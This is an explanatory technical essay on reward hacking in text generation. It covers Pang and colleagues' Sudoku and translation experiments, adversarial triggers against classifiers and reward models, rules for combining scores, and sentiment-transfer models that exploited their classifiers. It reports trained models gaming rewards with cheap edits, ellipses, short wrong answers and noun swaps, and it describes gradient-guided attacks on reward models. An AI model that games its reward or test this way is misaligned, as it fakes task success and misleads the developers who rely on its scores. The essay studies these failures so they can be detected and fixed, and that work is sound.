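In 2022, Pang and colleagues tested how text generators exploit learned rewards, using rewards whose flaws they knew in advance. Their models were small and specialised, some tiny even by the standards of the time. They give three reasons why a learned reward may give bad text high scores: systematic mistakes in the labels, accidental correlations in the training data, and outputs unlike anything in that data.

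One experiment treats Sudoku as a text generation task. The model receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, read row by row, and has to write the remaining cells. A classifier trained on labelled grids estimates the probability that the completed grid is valid, and this probability is the reward. Sudoku is convenient because a few lines of code can check whether a grid is actually valid, so performance on the intended task is as easy to measure as the reward.

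**Mislabelled data.** Pang and colleagues trained the first classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Among those labelled valid, they planted 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the dataset. These were the only grids in the dataset that ended in the digit 7. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on test data, but when given 1,000 other complete, invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted every one.

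Training on this reward pushed the average score above 0.8. If the scores had been accurate, about 80% of the grids would have been valid, but the true figure never reached 15%. Around 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct completions. A generator that imitated the "valid" grids, including those with planted errors, got 74.7% right. Imitation reproduces a rare error about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas a reward can give the highest score to outputs that contain it.

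The test set was very unlikely to reveal the problem. Its 50,000 grids were drawn from the same data, so about 25 of them would have been planted errors. These were also labeled "valid", so the classifier's answer counted as correct when it wrongly called them valid.

The design is harsh because no valid grids ended in 7, so all the evidence about that digit was misleading. Real labelling mistakes usually occur among correct examples of the same pattern, but automatic labels do go wrong systematically. For example, if a dataset splits reviews into sentences and gives each sentence its review's star rating, every complaint about parking in a five-star review is labelled as praise.

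**Naturally occurring correlations.** In the second experiment, all the labels were correct. The classifier was trained on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, and its test accuracy was 99.9%. Checking only the bottom row for repeated digits was nearly as good as checking the whole grid, because 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated digit in that row.

In the first 1,500 training steps, the generator wrote about 133,000 grids with no repeated digit in the last row, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for the valid ones. The classifier had learned a rule that worked on random grids, and the generator soon began producing grids where the rule fails.

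Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. They used a dataset in which experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each translation, and trained a scorer to predict whether each word lay outside the marked errors. The reward for a translation was the sum of its words' scores. In the expert data, 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") were free of error, since an ellipsis is rarely a mistranslation where a translator has chosen to use one. That doesn't mean adding one improves a sentence. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The reward had gone up, but BLEU against human references had fallen from 23.1 before this training to at most 21.0 after it.

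In another run, the word was "conduct". It made up 0.01% of the words in the expert data, and about 95% of its occurrences were free of error. That rate may not be much higher than the average word's, because annotators marked at most five errors per translation. The trained model nevertheless produced sentences such as "the newspaper in ankara has been able to conduct the military information". In a further run, the phrase was "in accordance with". In slides from a 2023 talk, Pang and colleagues compare banning such words one by one to whack-a-mole.

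**Cases outside the training data.** In the third Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's data ended in 1. The classifier accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. Its test accuracy was still 96.5% because the test grids also all ended in 1. After the generator was trained with the classifier's score as its reward, its average score was again above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

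AgreeSum is a summarisation task in which the summary must be faithful to every article in a group. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser on this task, using a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy as the reward. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but over 90% of the trained summariser's outputs had two or fewer. The classifier wasn't clearly wrong to rate these as faithful, since a summary that short can hardly contradict anything. The failure was partly due to the reward having no term for informativeness.

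The other experiment used BLEURT, the translation metric trained on human ratings, to reward a German-to-English system. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. For source sentences of more than 180 tokens, Pang and colleagues found that highly repetitive translations averaged 42.7 on BLEURT and translations with little repetition averaged 42.3. The metric did not penalise repetition, and translations of these long sentences became more repetitive during training. The overall BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5 and did not reveal the problem. Sentences this long are unusual, so this failure is narrower than the one with ellipses.

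All these runs included a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, but in the Sudoku experiments Pang and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward, which favours exploitation. They say they aimed to show that such failures exist, not that they are inevitable. The experiments show that high test accuracy, even 99.9%, does not make a reward model safe to train on.

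### Features of the data

A feature such as "..." or a clean bottom row is spurious because it predicts the label in the data but isn't what the label means. Researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the term. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the broadest view, that every correlation between a single word and a label in a complex language task is spurious. On this view, even "amazing" in a film review should leave the two labels equally likely, because its meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. In real reviews the word does favor one label, and the paper argues that models give simple features like this too much weight.

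Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, so correlation alone can't identify the harmful cases. It is better to ask whether changing the word would change the label. For example, "not" might be equally common in praise and complaints, and so not correlate with the label, yet adding it can reverse a sentence's meaning. An ellipsis may be more common in good translations even though adding one doesn't improve a translation. Eisenstein concludes that people have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are dangerous.

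A sentiment classifier learns how often a word such as "great" appears in positive reviews. Using the classifier's score to reward a rewriting model treats that association as the effect of inserting the word, which is a different quantity. In most reviews "great" is a reliable sign of praise, and it becomes misleading only when a model adds it to a sentence that it doesn't fit. The classifier can also associate words that carry no sentiment with a label, as happened with "game" and "phone" in Amazon reviews.

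Other classifiers trained on the same data are likely to rely on the same spurious feature, because it does correlate with the label in that data. Checking a suspicious output with one of them may therefore repeat the mistake.

### Weaknesses of one network

A network can also respond to a word for reasons that have little to do with how often it occurs with each label. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences of words that would change a model's answer on almost any input. If $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ the answer the attacker wants, and $L$ the loss that measures how far the model is from giving it, the search looks for the trigger

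$$t^{*}=\arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y},\,f(t;x))\big],$$

where $t;x$ is the input $x$ with the trigger in front. The search starts from a placeholder such as "the the the". It then uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement for each word would reduce the loss most, averaged over a batch of inputs, and repeats until the trigger stops improving.

In their search for triggers that fool sentiment classifiers, Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words, because the search would otherwise find what they call degenerate triggers, such as "amazing". Those are the obvious words for a rewriting model to use. The search still found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut the classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 86.6% to 23.6% when placed in front of them. Another trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different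 classifier, which read words character by character, fell from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative reviews when they began with "m&s~", which has no apparent connection to film reviews.

The two kinds of error can overlap, though. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The trigger "nobody" reduced accuracy on sentences that do follow to almost zero, even for a model that wasn't used in the search, whose accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so the attack had rediscovered a spurious feature. Choosing words for their strong associations, such as "no" or "tv", and inserting them also made the models fail.

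Only some of the words in triggers for a question-answering model matched patterns in the data. Deleting a few tokens from one trigger raised its success rate on a second model from 49.7% to 72.9%, which suggests that those tokens worked only because of quirks in the first model.

A second classifier with a different design can help show whether a fault in the reward comes from the first classifier or from the data. If the second classifier rejects outputs that the first accepts, the fault is probably in the first. If both accept them, the fault may be in the data, and checking the reward requires new data or a human reader.

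A rewriting model's chance of finding a nonsense trigger depends on how it is trained. With REINFORCE, the model has to sample the trigger before it can be rewarded for it, and a model that starts out fluent will almost never write "zoning tapping fiennes". Liu and colleagues instead pass gradients through the classifier to the rewriting model, which gives training much the same information that the trigger search uses.

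A fluency score should catch the crudest triggers, but some effective ones can still get through. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect ungrammatical triggers, and looks for sensible ones instead. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that were effective and looked natural to people.

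### Whether a larger classifier solves the problem

FastText and the networks of 2019 are small and old, and a large language model, which has seen far more text, may be harder to fool. For sentiment, there is good evidence that size helps. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters into classifiers, then attacked them by using gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each text. On film reviews, the attack changed almost 100% of the smallest model's correct answers, but less than 20% of those from a model with 12 billion parameters.

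Larger models were not more robust on every task. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The smallest and largest models both classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so accuracy on those emails did not reveal the difference in robustness. In a second model family, Qwen2.5, larger models were also somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's computation had a more consistent effect than model size, with attacks succeeding more often as they used more computation.

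Reward models for chatbots are a closer match to these classifiers because people routinely train on them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reward models, some with over 95% accuracy on a standard benchmark, by altering the benchmark's questions and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The drops were larger for more artificial changes, such as surrounding the text with quotation marks, but paraphrases and typing errors also caused them.

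One of the changes exposed a spurious feature in the benchmark. In its mathematics questions, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one had it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so part of its apparent ability to judge mathematics came from scoring boxed answers higher. A larger model can learn such a shortcut as easily as a small one, and doing so raises its benchmark score.

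These changes were fixed in advance. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) instead used an attack to search for changes that raise an answer's score. They tested three sizes of a strong existing reward model trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. In the first three columns below, the attack edits a bad answer until it outscores the good one. The last column gives the share of cases in which adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raises its score.

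| Parameters | Simple character and word edits | Swaps guided by gradients | Swaps proposed by a language model | Unrelated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle model is the hardest to fool, and the largest is about as easy to fool as the smallest. Adding an unrelated sentence seldom works at any size, but it works most often on the largest model. These results show that a bigger and more accurate scorer isn't necessarily more robust. Three models from one family can't establish a general law, though, and the largest has 8 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards. Prompting a much larger model to act as a judge is a different method with its own faults.

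The success rates are high partly because the attack scores up to 256 variants of an answer at each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. Many of the edited texts are gibberish that no fluent model would write. Testing with a weaker attack can make a scorer look much safer than it is. After Tamber and colleagues trained a search-engine model to resist simple edits, a weaker version of the attack succeeded against it 9% of the time and the full version 78%.

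Training a generator is also a persistent search, which is why Tamber and colleagues describe the model in training as an adversary of its reward model. In the second Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues' generator produced about 146,000 scored outputs in its first 1,500 steps. These outputs were for many different inputs, whereas the attack works on one answer at a time. But an edit like putting "great" in front works on almost any complaint, so a model that finds it once can keep using it.

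## Combining several scores into one reward

Training requires a single number for each output, so developers who use both a content score and a classifier score must combine them. This is meant to keep the generator from exploiting either score alone, because an unchanged copy gets a low classifier score and unrelated praise gets a low content score.

### Four ways to combine scores

Let $C$ be the content score and $S$ the style score, both between 0 and 1. The most common rule is a weighted sum, $wS+(1-w)C$. In general, no single model maximises several rewards at once, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the main workaround in practice. Developers of large language models also use it. For example, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the makers of Kimi k1.5 added a length score with its own weight to their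 other rewards.

The weights are hard to interpret when the scores have different units. Liu and colleagues gave similarity a weight of 20 and the classifier and fluency weights of 2 each. But the similarity score is at most 1, the classifier score is the logarithm of a probability, and the fluency score is a difference between two perplexities, which can be large. They chose the weights partly by reading outputs, because some settings with higher automatic scores did not look better to people.

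Luo and colleagues used a harmonic mean, to encourage the model to improve both scores:

$$R=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C\,S}{\beta^2 C+S}.$$

A weighted harmonic mean of the content score $C$ and the style score $S$, $(1+\beta^2)\,C S/(\beta^2 C+S)$, is low whenever either score is low. Luo and colleagues set $\beta=0.5$, which gives content four times the weight of style. A plain product, $C\cdot S$, is also low when either score is low. A threshold rule accepts an output only if every score reaches a minimum. Luo and colleagues applied one to their human ratings, counting a rewrite as successful only if it got at least 4 out of 5 on each of style, content and fluency.

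The table applies these rules to four rewrites of the complaint about the frozen patty. One replaces "just" with "great", a small change that satisfies the scores without doing the task. Another does the task by replacing "frozen". The self-BLEU values are real, but the classifier probabilities are invented.

| Output | self-BLEU | Classifier | Equal-weight sum | Product | Harmonic mean ($\beta=1$) | Both at least 0.7 |
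|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged complaint | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 | no |
| Unrelated praise | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| Genuine edit | 0.707 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | yes |
| Cheap edit | 0.880 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 | yes |

Every rule in the table ranks the genuine edit above the copy and the unrelated praise, and the product and harmonic mean have the widest margins. Combining scores therefore works against outputs that fail one score badly. But the cheap edit fails neither score, and no rule ranks it below the genuine edit.

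Improving one score in a combined reward can also lower another. Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, trained a model on paired examples to make informal sentences formal. Before any reward training, it had a BLEU of 0.263 against human references and a style accuracy of 77.4%. Adding a classifier term raised accuracy to 80.1% but lowered BLEU to 0.240. Adding a BLEU term instead raised BLEU to 0.272 but lowered accuracy to 74.9%. With both terms, BLEU was 0.259 and accuracy was 77.2%, both slightly below their starting values.

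### When the cheap edit wins on every score

The last two rows of the table illustrate a general problem, called dominance. Suppose a cheap edit scores at least as well as the genuine edit on every component, and the combining rule $f$ never falls when a component rises. Start with the genuine edit's scores and replace them one at a time with the cheap edit's. No replacement can lower the reward, so

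$$f(\text{scores of the cheap edit})\ \ge\ f(\text{scores of the genuine edit}).$$

This holds for weighted sums with any non-negative weights, for products, for harmonic means and for thresholds. Neither tuning the weights nor switching to another rule of this kind can help. At best the two edits tie, as they do when both pass the thresholds. Raising the minimum self-BLEU to 0.8 would break the tie in favour of the superficial edit.

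If the classifier prefers the genuine edit, dominance no longer applies, but the cheap edit can still win. Give the genuine edit a perfect 1.0 and leave the cheap edit at 0.95. The cheap edit still wins under the product, by 0.84 to 0.71, and under the harmonic mean, by 0.91 to 0.83. Under a weighted sum, the genuine edit wins only if

$$w+(1-w)\,0.707\ >\ 0.95\,w+(1-w)\,0.880,$$

which requires $0.05\,w>0.173\,(1-w)$, so the classifier's weight $w$ must exceed about 0.78. At that weight, losing 0.35 of self-BLEU costs the model no more than losing 0.10 of classifier probability. The change that blocks the cheap edit therefore makes it less costly to discard content.

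The genuine edit scores higher under the product only if the classifier gives the superficial edit less than 0.80. Under the harmonic mean, the limit is 0.78 with equal weights and 0.47 with $\beta=0.5$, although the last figure doesn't describe the system of Luo and colleagues, who used a reconstruction score for content. On the similarity score used by Liu and colleagues, the superficial edit leads by 0.061, which becomes 1.22 points of reward under their published weight of 20. If the reward consisted only of the similarity and classifier terms, the genuine edit would score higher only if the classifier gave the superficial edit less than 54% of the probability it gave the genuine one.

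It is also generous to assume that the classifier gives the genuine edit a perfect score. On Yelp, the classifier that Luo and colleagues used for evaluation assigned the target sentiment to only 74.0% of human rewrites, compared with 85.6% of their own model's outputs. Human rewrites also overlap less with the input than the systems' outputs do, so on average they score lower on both components.

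One fix is to add a score that is higher for the genuine edit, such as a measure of fluency that detects the stray "great". The other is to lower the reward when overlap gets too high, but this would also penalise good rewrites that need only one new word, such as "The food is awful".

### When one score is easier to earn

A combined reward can also fail when every component is sound. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using agent, describes a reward that added a score for correct answers to four scores for good conduct, such as avoiding redundant steps. The conduct points were often easier to earn, so a model could collect them while neglecting correctness.

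In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward that gave equal weight to a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. A correct answer in the same format would have earned more, but once most of the sampled answers were wrong, training had few correct ones to reinforce.

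By the end of training, the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three test sets had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under the same reward, so the failure isn't inevitable. Yuan and colleagues then adjusted the weights during training, raising the weight of any score that lagged behind the others, fluctuated or stopped improving. With this change, the Qwen model reached 60.7%. They warn that their method doesn't validate the scores themselves, and it can't stop one score from dominating the others, because the reward at each step is still a weighted sum.

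Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, proved a result about this failure in a small model of training. There is a primary score $P$, such as correctness, and an auxiliary score $A$, such as brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses between two useful actions (a third earns nothing):

- The auxiliary-favouring action always earns $A$, and also earns $P$ with probability $\eta$.
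- The primary-favouring action earns both with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns $P$ alone with probability $\rho$, or nothing.

The combining rule $f$ is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same reward for either score alone. It must also never fall when a score rises, and must give more for one score than for none. The auxiliary-favouring action then has the higher expected reward, by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big).$$

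Li and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. For example, with $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and the plain sum as the reward, the primary-favouring action gets the right answer 91% of the time and earns 1.01 on average, while the auxiliary-favouring action gets it only 10% of the time but earns 1.10. Li and colleagues started their model with a 45% chance of choosing the primary-favouring action and a 5% chance of choosing the auxiliary-favouring one. The probability of the primary-favouring action rose for a while, but the auxiliary-favouring action eventually displaced it.

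The theorem describes an averaged version of GRPO, without sampling noise, and the takeover can be extremely slow when $\eta$ or $\rho$ is close to 1. The result also depends heavily on its assumptions, particularly that the auxiliary-favouring action always earns its score. Under these assumptions, the proof shows that starting with a strong preference for the primary task gives no lasting protection.

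In their experiments, Li and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is right. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
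| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gated reward (explained below) | 0.581 | 175 |

Models trained on the sum wrote a bare guess. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained this way answered 1, where the correct answer is 4. (The low score before training probably owes something to the limit of 512 tokens, which would have cut off many answers.)

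The failure of the minimum is surprising, because it rewards only answers that are both correct and short. When each score is 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product. It probably fails because guesses are sometimes correct, and a correct guess is always short, so it earns full reward. A long correct solution earns nothing, so training does little to encourage longer reasoning.

The small weight on brevity failed because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between rewards. If none of eight answers is right and four are short, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether the weight on brevity is 0.1 or 0.001. On hard problems, where whole groups are wrong, reducing the weight therefore doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief.

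The severity of the collapse varied. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the sum, with a limit of 512 tokens for a short answer, reached an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. When the auxiliary score instead rewarded negative answers, which are rarely right, the same model's accuracy fell to 0.044.

### Gating, and what it depends on

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for the auxiliary score only when the primary one is satisfied. With one auxiliary score the reward is

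$$R=P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda A}{1+\lambda}.$$

Li and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, so a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. Unlike the minimum, this rule still rewards a correct answer that is too long. A group with only wrong answers now produces no update, since every reward in it is 0. In their simplified model, they prove that training with this reward converges on the primary-favouring action, provided that $\rho>0$ and $\eta<1$. On Qwen3-4B, the gated reward kept most of the gain in correctness and made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone.

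Gating also works when the auxiliary score is flawed. With the reward for negative answers, gated training reached a pass@4 of 0.632 on Qwen3-4B, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, while the plain sum gave 0.041. Gating does not offer the same protection when the primary score, called the anchor, is flawed. In these experiments, the anchor compared the final answer with a known correct one, which is hard to exploit, but style transfer has no such check.

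Suppose the style classifier is the anchor, with any probability above 0.5 counting as a pass, and self-BLEU is the auxiliary score. Both edits to the frozen patty complaint pass, and the superficial edit scores 0.94 against 0.85 for the genuine one. If self-BLEU is the anchor and the classifier is at 0.95 for both, the superficial edit scores 0.86 against 0.69. The gated reward never falls when either score rises, so the dominance argument also applies to it.

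Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training briefly on each score alone and picking the one that moves the model least from its starting point. In their experiments, this method always selected correctness. In style transfer, it would probably select the content score, because a model that starts out copying its input already scores well on content and would change little in training. A complaint copied unchanged would then satisfy the anchor perfectly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a score that moves the model only a little doesn't necessarily reflect what people want.

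Plotting each component separately during training can reveal that one score is easier to raise than another. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, for example, accuracy fell while the total reward rose. The plots won't reveal that one easy edit dominates, because all the scores can rise together. Detecting such an edit requires a reader or a score that isn't part of the reward.

### Averages over a test set

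A reward applies to one output at a time, but researchers usually compare systems by their average scores. Liu and colleagues, for instance, used the mean of style accuracy and BLEU to choose the model from which to start reward training. If each score is an average over all the outputs, researchers can't tell from the two scores whether the same outputs did well on both.

Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, exploited this with a deliberately useless procedure. They found the outputs in a batch of rewritten Yelp reviews that a classifier placed in the wrong style. They replaced each one with a copy of whichever correctly styled output in the batch had the highest BLEU with the original review. A review could therefore receive the rewrite of another review on a different subject.

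Style accuracy rose to 100%, and BLEU against human rewrites also rose. Self-BLEU changed no more than it did when retraining the same model from scratch, which could shift it by up to 8 points. All four model designs tested showed this pattern, so a comparison on these averages would have favoured the doctored outputs.

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a system that does no style transfer. It either copies the input or returns a random sentence in the target style. The copies score well on similarity, the random sentences score well on style, and both are usually fluent. On formality transfer, the geometric mean of the system's average similarity, style and fluency scores was 58.9, compared with 58.7 and 58.5 for two leading systems. On a task involving Shakespeare's English, it beat only one of the two.

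Krishna and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the scores for each sentence before averaging:

$$J=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{ACC}(x)\cdot\mathrm{SIM}(x)\cdot\mathrm{FL}(x),$$

where $X$ is the test set. ACC is 1 if a classifier finds the target style in the output and 0 otherwise, SIM is the similarity score, and FL is 1 if another classifier judges the output grammatical and 0 otherwise. Take a test set of two sentences, with one copy (ACC 0, SIM 1) and one unrelated sentence (ACC 1, SIM 0), both fluent. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with a geometric mean of 0.63, but $J$ is 0. On the formality data, the system that does no style transfer scored 7.3 on $J$, while the two real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

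The order of operations matters here because the scores are multiplied. With a weighted sum, combining the scores for each sentence and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first. Of 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, only three measured performance by combining scores at the sentence level, and all three used human ratings. Both methods remain in use. *RLPrompt* (2022), which also trains for style transfer with a classifier and a content score, reports $J$ alongside the geometric mean.

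Joint scoring limits the gain from duplicated outputs but doesn't eliminate it. An output in the wrong style contributes 0 to $J$, so replacing it with any fluent sentence in the right style can only help, by as much as that sentence happens to resemble the input. The components' own errors also remain. When people judged meaning and grammar instead of the automatic scores, the two real systems' joint scores fell from 20.0 and 18.6 to 7.3 and 10.0. (The order reversed too, though with only 150 rated sentences per system that could be chance.)

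In the frozen patty example, the result depends on the grammar classifier. If it rejects "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one", $J$ is 0 for that sentence. If the grammar and style classifiers both accept both edits, that sentence scores 0.946 and the genuine edit scores 0.885.

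## Sentiment transfer: what the trained models did

Arithmetic on single sentences can show that a reward favours a bad edit, but not that a model will learn to make it. Liu and colleagues trained models on two sets of reviews and reported figures for the models that exploited the scores, the tests that exposed them, and the results after repairs.

### The generator and its rewards

The generator was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It took a review sentence followed by a marker for the desired sentiment, and generated the rewrite as a continuation.

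Training had two stages. In the first, the model rewrote a sentence into the opposite sentiment and then back again, and the loss fell as the model gave the original sentence a higher probability when rewriting back. A second loss term used a classifier to push the initial rewrite towards the new sentiment. A third trained the model to copy a sentence when the marker matched the sentiment it already had.

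The second stage kept the copying term and replaced the return trip with a set of rewards. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, they were

$$r_{\text{cls}}=\log f(y),\qquad r_{\text{sim}}=\mathrm{SIMILE}(x,y),\qquad r_{\text{lang}}=\mathrm{PPL}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}(y),\qquad r_{\text{adv}}=\log d(y).$$

$f(y)$ is the style classifier's probability for the target sentiment, and SIMILE is the similarity of averaged word vectors, with a length penalty. The third reward is positive when the output has a lower perplexity than the input. The last reward comes from a discriminator, a second network trained alongside the generator to distinguish its outputs from real review sentences, and $d(y)$ is the discriminator's probability that $y$ is real.

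The classifier did not read finished sentences during training. At each position $i$ it received

$$\hat{w}_i=\sum_{w}p_i(w)\,v_w,$$

the average of all the word vectors $v_w$, weighted by the generator's probability for each word. If "great" had a probability of 1% in first position, then 1% of its vector was in the mix, and the gradient could indicate that more of it would raise the score. Training could therefore favour "great" before the generator had written it even once. The similarity and fluency rewards scored only the model's most probable output for each input, not random samples. It was probably the classifier's gradient that found the cheap edits, while the other rewards failed to block them.

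Liu and colleagues used a fastText classifier for testing and a convolutional network of Kim's design for the reward. Both were trained on the same labelled reviews.

### Yelp: a strong word in front

One version went through the second stage without the discriminator or the fluency reward. It learned to put a word with strong sentiment in front of the sentence and change little or nothing else. The table compares it with the model from the end of the first stage and with the final model, which had all four rewards. BLEU is measured against human rewrites.

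| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without the first word | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 91.7% | – | 392 | 18.7 |
| No discriminator or fluency reward | 95.2% | 58.4% | 353 | 20.7 |
| All four rewards | 94.2% | 88.2% | 292 | 20.7 |

The exploiting model would have ranked first on two of the usual metrics, accuracy and BLEU, and in the middle on perplexity. The five earlier systems in the comparison reached at most 89.0% accuracy and 19.8 BLEU. Testing with a different classifier from the one used in the reward did not reveal the problem.

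Deleting the first word of every output lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, so the classification depended on that one word in at least that share of outputs. Adding a word in front was a common trick, but the model also made other changes. More than half of the outputs still had the target sentiment, according to the classifier, after losing their first word. If the model had only put a word in front of each unchanged input, accuracy would have fallen to about 4.1%, the score for unchanged inputs.

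Some good rewrites also begin with their sentiment word, as in "great food", and deleting it would hurt them too. The final model's 6-point drop roughly indicates how often that happens. The test also misses misplaced words anywhere else in the sentence.

Adding the discriminator and the fluency reward fixed this fault, and Liu and colleagues credit the discriminator in particular. It suits this kind of fault because it keeps learning. Once many outputs begin with "great" followed by an ordinary sentence, the discriminator can easily recognise them by that opening, and the reward for using it falls. The two additions lowered accuracy by one point and did not lower BLEU.

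The exploit may also vary between training runs. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues list a model trained without "fluency rewards", a term they use to include the discriminator. By that description, this model had the same rewards as the exploiting model, but its accuracy was 92.1%, compared with the exploiting model's 95.2%. They don't explain the difference.

### Amazon: "game" and "phone"

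The second dataset consists of Amazon product reviews, with about 280,000 training sentences for each sentiment. Some products appear mostly in one kind of review. In the training data, the word "game" occurs 7,548 times in negative text and 58 times in positive text. "Phone" is more common in positive text, with 8,947 occurrences there and 2,742 in negative text. A classifier can use both words to predict the label, though neither expresses an opinion.

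With the classifier held fixed during the second stage, the generator learned to swap nouns. In a cook's praise, it changed only "oven" to "game", producing "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully", which still contains the positive word "wonderfully". In a warning not to waste money on "these jeans", it changed "waste" to "need" and "jeans" to "phones".

Liu and colleagues counted the two words in the rewrites of 500 positive and 500 negative test sentences. Their count includes rewrites by two earlier systems, B-GST and Tag&Gen. B-GST deletes the sentiment words and has a language model rewrite the sentence. Tag&Gen replaces those words with a placeholder and then fills it in.

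| | "game", positive inputs | "game", negative inputs | "phone", positive inputs | "phone", negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Human rewrites | 1 | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Fixed classifier | 291 | 0 | 190 | 4 |
| Final model | 26 | 0 | 19 | 45 |
| Tag&Gen | 69 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| B-GST | 55 | 0 | 13 | 44 |

The model with the fixed classifier used the word "game" 291 times when making positive reviews negative, although none of those reviews mentioned a game. All four systems, including the final model, removed "game" from all ten places where it appeared in negative reviews, while the human writers kept it each time. This suggests that deleting a mention of a product can be as useful to a generator as inserting one.

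The two columns of counts for "phone" under the fixed classifier appear to be swapped. "Phone" is a sign of praise in this data, so the generator should have added it when rewriting complaints as praise and removed it when rewriting praise as complaints. If the columns are switched, the counts fit this pattern, rising from 6 to 190 in the rewritten complaints and falling from 20 to 4 in the rewritten praise.

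The exploiting model, trained with the fixed classifier, reached 83.2% accuracy on fastText, compared with 62.2% for the final model and 43.0% for the human rewrites. To check whether fastText itself was at fault, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a much larger pretrained network. On this classifier, the exploiting model scored 70.4%, the final model 57.6% and the human rewrites 51.3%. The exploiting model's lead over the human rewrites shrank from 40 points to 19, so the exploit worked less well on the larger network. But that network was trained on the same reviews, and it still scored the noun swaps higher than competent human writing.

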